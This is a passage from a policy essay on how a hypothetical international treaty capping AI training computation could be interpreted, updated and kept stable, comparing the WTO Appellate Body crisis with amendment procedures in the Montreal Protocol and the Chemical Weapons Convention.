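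However, having only a few decision-makers could make mistakes easier to correct. The three NAFTA governments overruled arbitrators with a short joint note, and two Council members could do the same to the technical body. But they would have to agree, which was easier for NAFTA's governments because all three expected to be sued. If a reading of "training run" burdened China and helped the United States, the two countries would lack that shared interest, and no other member could break the deadlock.

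The treaty has no compulsory court, which removes the problem that most angered the United States at the WTO. The technical body cannot impose a series of interpretations on an unwilling great power, and no appeals tribunal can turn an initial mistake into a precedent. A grievance like the one over zeroing could not develop in the same way, at least for the two Council members.

But the great powers can also stretch the treaty. The United States might treat a Chinese distillation project as a breach and sabotage the data center running it. Under Article XII, the Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but the United States sits on the Council and could apparently block a finding against itself. A court might have rejected this broad reading of the treaty before anyone acted on it.

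A shared fear of disaster could also make governments more tolerant of expansive readings. Finke assumes that signatories would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and thinks this would make them care less about sovereignty. Governments did accept nuclear inspections they would probably have refused in other fields. A reading that closes a real path to an uncontrollable AI protects everyone, including the country it restricts, whereas a ban on zeroing offered American steelmakers no comparable benefit.

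Still, this fear might fade. If the treaty worked and nothing terrible happened for five years, some politicians would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Even governments that remained afraid would disagree about whose companies should bear the cost of a new restriction.

A forced reading like those at the WTO therefore seems less likely under this draft, at least for the two great powers, but a serious dispute over interpretation would be much more dangerous.

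### When a narrow reading makes the treaty useless

A treaty can also fail because nobody updates it. Suppose the limit stays at 10²⁴ operations and the technical body counts only the computation that trains the new model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after three years a lawful run can match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at signing. Distillation could take developers further. They would be approaching the systems the treaty was meant to prevent without violating it.

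Meanwhile, the parties would still have inspectors in their data centers, give up profitable products and research, and risk exposing secrets to a rival. A government that had signed because it feared superintelligence would get little protection from the treaty in return, and might leave to pursue its own defenses. Governments that had always doubted the danger would find it even easier to justify leaving.

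In Finke's exit scenario, the signatories withdraw because a country outside the treaty is catching up, not because a tribunal has added to their obligations. Finke thinks the outside country's progress might even meet the Vienna Convention's strict test for leaving a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances.

The draft makes this failure fairly likely because the old rule stays in force if the parties do nothing. An emergency change expires after 30 days unless both powers approve it, and either power can veto a permanent change. WTO members also found it very hard to change their rules. But an anti-dumping rule still does most of what it did when governments agreed on it, even without updates, whereas a fixed limit on computation allows runs that are three times as powerful each year, at the assumed rate.

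Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to avoid arguments over vague words, and cite as a precedent the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. That limit was easier to keep stable because kilotons measure the size of the explosion. The number of computing operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, and how closely it tracks capability keeps changing. A precise number can therefore delay an argument about interpretation without preventing it.

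Interpretation could not close every gap. A developer can sometimes get better results from an existing model by writing better prompts or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so no good-faith reading of Article II would count either as a training run. If these methods became dangerous, the parties would need to amend the treaty or use another power in it. A technical body that declared prompting to be training would deserve the charge of overreach more than the Appellate Body did in most of its cases.

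A treaty can survive for a long time without formal amendment. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but have adapted it by consensus at review conferences every five years, so no court had to impose the changes. The example is only partly encouraging, since North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. The main danger that treaty addresses also changes more slowly than AI does.

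There is less direct evidence for the risk of reading a treaty too narrowly than for the risk of overreach, because the record of the Appellate Body and the other tribunals is mostly about judges who went too far. But a treaty that gradually stops mattering may produce no dramatic ruling or walkout for scholars to study, so the shortage of famous cases is a poor reason to think that narrow readings are safe.

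A technical body that put off small changes for fear of overreach could also end up needing a much larger one, which the parties would find harder to accept. To keep the treaty as strict as it was at signing, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds after one year, but by 96 percent after three. China or the United States might agree to the first cut. By the third year, companies would have built products and data centers around the old limit, and a 96 percent cut would look like a new treaty.

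## Treaty provisions that could prevent a similar breakdown

Drafters of an AI treaty can try to control how its rules are interpreted, or they can make the rules easier to change so that less depends on interpretation. They can also prepare for a powerful party that objects anyway. Most of these provisions have a precedent, but several would have helped the United States less at the WTO than one might expect.

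### A power to overrule that parties can use

An AI treaty could let its parties keep the right to replace a tribunal's interpretation with their own. The WTO's version of this right, Article IX:2, failed because it formally required the support of three-quarters of all members, and in practice members acted only by consensus. A workable version might require two-thirds of the votes cast, set a deadline for the vote of a few months after a request, and apply the new interpretation only to later disputes. The government that won the original case would then keep its victory, so a powerful loser would have less reason to pressure it.

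Even this version would probably not have brought back zeroing, because the United States would have needed votes from exporting countries whose companies paid the higher duties. It had more support on the definition of a "public body", but only seven other members criticized that ruling when the DSB adopted it. A power to overrule helps when a majority thinks a tribunal has made a mistake, but does little for a government that is nearly alone. The power might still have made the Appellate Body more cautious, and the United States would have found it harder to blame three judges for a rule that most governments had just voted to keep.

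The main drawback of letting governments overrule interpretations of an AI treaty is that they could use this power to loosen the rules for themselves. If the United States and China controlled it, they could agree to read "training run" so narrowly that the limit no longer covered their own companies' projects. Requiring some of the other parties to agree as well would reduce this risk but make overruling harder.

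### Rulings that bind only one dispute

Under WTO rules, past rulings do not bind later panels, but the Appellate Body weakened this rule by expecting panels to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. An AI treaty could be stricter by forbidding tribunals to give past rulings any weight, or by not creating a standing appeals tribunal.

The United States would have won some zeroing cases and kept the method in those, but it would still have lost many others. Lawyers also tend to follow earlier reasoning even when they have no duty to, as WTO panels did after the Appellate Body closed.

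Inconsistent rulings would do more harm under an AI treaty than they do in trade. Suppose one panel decides that a Chinese company must count the computation used to generate training data toward its limit, and another later decides that an American company doesn't have to. The two countries would then have different limits. Such a difference is an annoyance in trade, but a government restricts its AI companies mainly because it expects its rival to accept the same restriction.

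### Sending open questions back to the parties

A treaty could also bar a tribunal from filling gaps. If the text left a point open, the tribunal would say so and refer the question to a committee of the parties.

A provision for referring open questions might have changed the ruling on double duties, in which the Appellate Body admitted that the treaty did not expressly ban them for domestic subsidies. It would have had less effect on the zeroing rulings, because the Appellate Body thought the anti-dumping text already contained the answer. The tribunal has to decide whether a question is open, so it would seldom refer one that it felt confident answering.

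The treaty also has to specify what happens while the committee talks. At the WTO, the importing country would presumably have kept its duties in the meantime, possibly for decades, because members rarely agreed on anything contested. This arrangement would have suited the United States much better than its trading partners.

An AI treaty could use the opposite default and apply the more cautious reading for, say, six months. A company might lose half a year to a restriction that the parties then rejected, but nobody could finish a dangerous training run while the parties argued about a definition. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can ask the technical body to hold closed sessions on a dispute and recommend a solution, but the draft doesn't say which reading applies in the meantime.

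### Deference to national readings

Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement required panels to accept any permissible reading of the agreement. It failed to restrain the Appellate Body because the Appellate Body itself decided which readings were permissible, using rules of interpretation that it thought should lead to one answer.

Stronger wording could limit the majority's power to reject a government's reading of the treaty. For example, the treaty could say that a government wins unless every judge on the case finds its reading untenable. Under that rule, the United States would have won on zeroing against targeted dumping in 2016, when one of the three Appellate Body members dissented. It might also have won the 2009 case in which one member found substantial arguments on both sides. Judges might respond by hiding their disagreements, but they would find the rule harder to interpret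 away.

Deference to a government's tenable reading of the treaty would probably have done more than any other restraint on the interpreter to prevent the American grievance. It would also be the most dangerous restraint to copy into a limit on computation. China could exclude data generation from its total, the United States could exclude something else, and both readings might be tenable. Deference makes more sense for how a government carries out its duties at home, such as which agency inspects data centers or how it punishes violations.

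### Changing limits by vote: the ozone treaty

If governments can update a rule themselves, a tribunal has less reason to stretch it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets them do this by separating adjustments from amendments. An adjustment can tighten the limits on a substance that the treaty already controls. Adding a new substance requires the slower amendment procedure.

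The parties base an adjustment on regular scientific, technical and economic assessments, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, provided it has the support of most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adopted adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

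Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote on a proposal that needs 100 votes in total and a majority of each group. If 90 developing countries and 15 others support it, it has 105 votes but still fails, because 15 is not a majority of 50. The group majorities prevent either group from imposing a cut on the other.

The protocol originally had a different safeguard, which required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, according to an amendment text published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme. That gave the heaviest users more power. An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power in the same way, but if the United States had 60 percent of the total and China 15 percent, China would probably not sign, because only the United States could block a change alone.

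Governments used the adjustment procedure in September 2007 to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals meant as temporary substitutes for more harmful ones. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* moved the deadline from 2030 to 2020 for developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones, with an exception for small amounts to service equipment. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and cut it by 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025.

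Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that China had warned about a lack of alternatives and economic harm, and that Russia wanted a study of the costs. Several developing countries said they needed money. In the final decision, governments promised "stable and sufficient" funding to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs. President George W. Bush said the next week that governments had reached consensus, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*.

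The adjustment needed no ratification, which gave it a large advantage over an amendment. By that meeting, only 132 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified an amendment from 1999.

The HCFC decision doesn't show how a major power would react to losing a vote, because nobody was outvoted, though the possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to bargain. The ozone convention to which the protocol belongs still had 198 parties, or every eligible government, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Binding adjustments have evidently not driven governments away, though the funding and the availability of substitutes probably helped a lot.

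At the WTO, a similar procedure could have settled details of how the Appellate Body worked, such as its deadline for deciding appeals and what to do when members' terms expired. It would not have resolved the dispute over zeroing, because exporting countries would have voted for a ban or blocked its repeal. The United States would then have lost to other governments instead of to judges.

### One objection causes a delay: chemical weapons

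The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates technical changes from amendments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an amendment fails if a single party votes against it. Technical and administrative changes to most of the annexes, and all changes to the lists of chemicals, follow an easier route:

- The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
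- The Executive Council, a smaller group of governments, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
- If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days.
- If anyone objects, all the parties decide at their next conference. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* tells them to seek consensus, wait 24 hours if they can't find it, and then decide by two-thirds of those voting.

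An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the official notice. One government can therefore delay a change but not stop it. However, the negotiators excluded the rules on challenge inspections, the treaty's most intrusive, from this procedure.

The parties first changed the lists after attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020), Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of Novichoks that October, and Russia made a competing proposal with five parts. In January 2019, the Council recommended the first proposal but not Russia's. Russia objected in April, as the treaty allowed, which sent both proposals to the November conference.

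Russia then dropped the one part of its list that other governments would not accept, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, even though Britain and its allies had blamed Russia for the attack. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Russia knew that an objection could not block the listing forever, and it got most of its own proposal by negotiating.

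The procedure was still slow, taking about 19 months from the first proposal to the new rules, and it began only when somebody made a proposal. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the lists had not changed since 1997. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new weapon. AI developers and governments might hide a new training method for similar reasons.

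Novichok attacks were illegal even though the convention's lists omitted the agents, because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general ban on building superintelligence with a technical annex that defines which projects need inspection. An outdated annex would then weaken monitoring without making a dangerous project lawful. But the general ban would need interpretation, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party might use force against a project it believed broke the ban.

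Voting can also move a dispute to another decision, because the governments that lose a vote may still control something the majority needs. In June 2018, OPCW members voted, over opposition, to give the organization a role in identifying who had used chemical weapons. Later that year, according to CBW Events, they could not agree by consensus on a budget that included money for this work.

### Changes that lapse

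The 30-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft follow a third procedure. The procedures differ mainly in what happens if one party objects or nobody acts.

| Procedure | Power of one objector | Result if governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Can vote no, but two-thirds can bind it | The old limit stays |
| Chemical list change that the Council recommends | Can send it to a conference, where two-thirds can adopt it | The change passes |
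| Emergency change in the AI draft | The United States or China can end it after 30 days | The change lapses |

A temporary change is easier to accept because a mistake does not last. But 30 days is too short to change much, since a developer could wait for it to end. Finke similarly notes that when an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect the restrictions to end can spend the time preparing to expand. A temporary limit would work better if it lasted about a year and the technical body had to publish test results before it ended. The draft already lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need revising.

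If each disputed interpretation of WTO rules had expired after five years unless members renewed it by consensus, the United States could have ended the ban on zeroing without closing the Appellate Body. However, exporters would have lost a protection they had won through litigation, and weaker countries would have had good reason to distrust the whole system.

### Escape with compensation

A treaty can let a party break a rule temporarily if that party gives something in return, much as the United States did when it withdrew its gambling commitment.

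With such a clause in the Anti-Dumping Agreement, Washington could have kept zeroing in exchange for lowering tariffs on other goods. It might have accepted that deal in the early years, just as it later paid Brazil so that it could keep American cotton subsidies. But the clause would not have satisfied Robert Lighthizer, who objected to binding rulings in general, and American companies that lost tariff protection would also have complained.

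An AI treaty should not let countries temporarily escape its rules on large training runs in exchange for payment. If a country trains a model that nobody can control, no payment can undo that. Even a safe model could give the country a lead that its rivals would not accept for any payment. Temporary escape is more suitable for duties where delay does limited damage, such as moving chips into monitored buildings by a deadline.

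The ozone treaty uses compensation in a more promising way, by paying developing countries to comply. By 2007, governments had pledged more than $2 billion to its fund. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such access might matter a lot to a small country, but probably much less to China or the United States.

### Keeping the institutions open

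Different appointment rules would have had the most direct effect on the Appellate Body. If members could have filled seats by a two-thirds vote, or if judges had stayed in office until their successors arrived, the United States could not have emptied the tribunal by itself. It could still have ignored rulings or left the WTO, but either step would have had worse consequences for it than withholding consent to appointments.

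If judges can stay after their terms expire, governments that like them can block their successors. A treaty could cap the extra time at one year and then fill the seat by drawing lots from a list that the parties approved in advance. It should also state what judges may do after their terms expire, since one of the United States' complaints was about the Appellate Body's own rule on this.

In an AI treaty, the official who stays on might be the technical body's Director-General, who can change the limits in an emergency. China or the United States would worry about being stuck with someone it distrusted. The treaty could let a Director-General whose term has ended continue routine monitoring but not make emergency changes. Either country could then stop emergency changes by blocking a successor, but inspections would continue.

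A treaty can also provide standby arbitration for appeals. WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) only after the crisis began, and it covers only governments that chose to join. If the original treaty had sent appeals to arbitrators whenever the Appellate Body lacked a quorum, no government could have blocked a ruling by appealing to a body that was unable to hear the case.

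Arbitration should start automatically, because governments in a bitter dispute may avoid a voluntary procedure. After the Salisbury attack, Russia told Britain to use the Chemical Weapons Convention's formal clarification process. Britain took the matter to the OPCW without using that process, as Kelle recounts. In an AI treaty, arbitrators could at first decide only narrow factual questions, such as how many operations a training run had used. A great power would accept this more readily than a court that could define "training run".

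### What a veto protects and what it blocks

A veto protects a government from obligations it doesn't want, but it also lets that government block a treaty update that everyone else needs. Majority voting makes updates easier but increases the risk that an outvoted power will cheat or leave.

More vetoes make updating much harder. Suppose each power independently has a 70 percent chance of approving a needed change. Two powers will both approve it 49 percent of the time, but five will all approve it only 17 percent of the time. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries may join the Executive Council, and each would have a veto.

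Drafters can reduce this problem by making updates automatic. The treaty could cut the computation limit by two-thirds every year unless both powers agreed to stop, so neither power could block a cut alone. The ozone treaty's phase-out dates work in a similar way, since the cuts take effect without a new vote.

The schedule rests on a forecast, which could be wrong. If training became only twice as efficient each year, after three years the limit would be more than three times as strict as planned. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the limit would be about 37 times as loose as planned. A schedule would also need a way to end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organization created at the start would set the conditions for safely relaxing the rules.

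### One lower limit under three treaties

Suppose an AI treaty with 60 parties limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. Tests show that models trained near the limit are becoming dangerous. The technical body wants to cut the limit by two-thirds, to about 3.3 × 10²³, which would offset a year in which training becomes three times as efficient. The United States and 44 other parties agree, but China refuses because one of its companies is preparing a run of 5 × 10²³ operations. The two countries' roles could easily be reversed.

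| | Veto treaty | Majority treaty | Mixed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cut | Lapses after 30 days unless both powers agree | None | Two-thirds can impose it for 12 months, once |
| Permanent cut | Both powers must agree | Two-thirds can impose it, starting after 180 days | Both powers must agree |
| Escape | None | None | One run already in preparation, under joint inspection and with compensation |
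| Notice to leave | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Under the veto treaty, the Director-General cuts the limit at once, but China lets the change lapse, and the old limit returns after 30 days. The two powers may also start refusing to approve each other's large training runs, as they could under Scher and colleagues' draft. China has not had to accept a new rule, but the old limit allows increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

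Under the majority treaty, 45 votes exceed the 40 needed, so the cut becomes binding after 180 days. If China gives notice immediately, it is still bound by the new limit for about six months before it can lawfully leave. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it could leave about two months before the cut began. If China stays, this treaty gives the best protection. If it leaves, the other parties face a stricter limit while one of the strongest AI developers faces none, which could be worse than no cut.

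Under the mixed treaty, the cut takes effect quickly and lasts a year. China can let its company finish the planned run if inspectors from both powers watch it and China gives up an equal amount of other training that year. Arbitrators settle any disagreement about the count. Leaving the treaty would not help China much, because the cut would expire by the time its 12 months' notice ended.

The cut would keep the most capable lawful models at roughly the same level for that year, except for the model from the exempted run. China and the United States could use the time to examine test results and negotiate a permanent limit. If they didn't agree on one, the old limit would return, and the treaty would be as loose as the veto version.

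The mixed treaty seems the best of the three, mainly because losing a vote would harm a great power, but not enough to make leaving attractive. It would still be hard to negotiate. Before knowing which of them would need the protection, both powers would have to accept that other countries could restrict their AI companies for a year. If the danger were urgent, a year might also be too short. No voting rule could force China or the United States to obey a limit it had decided to break.
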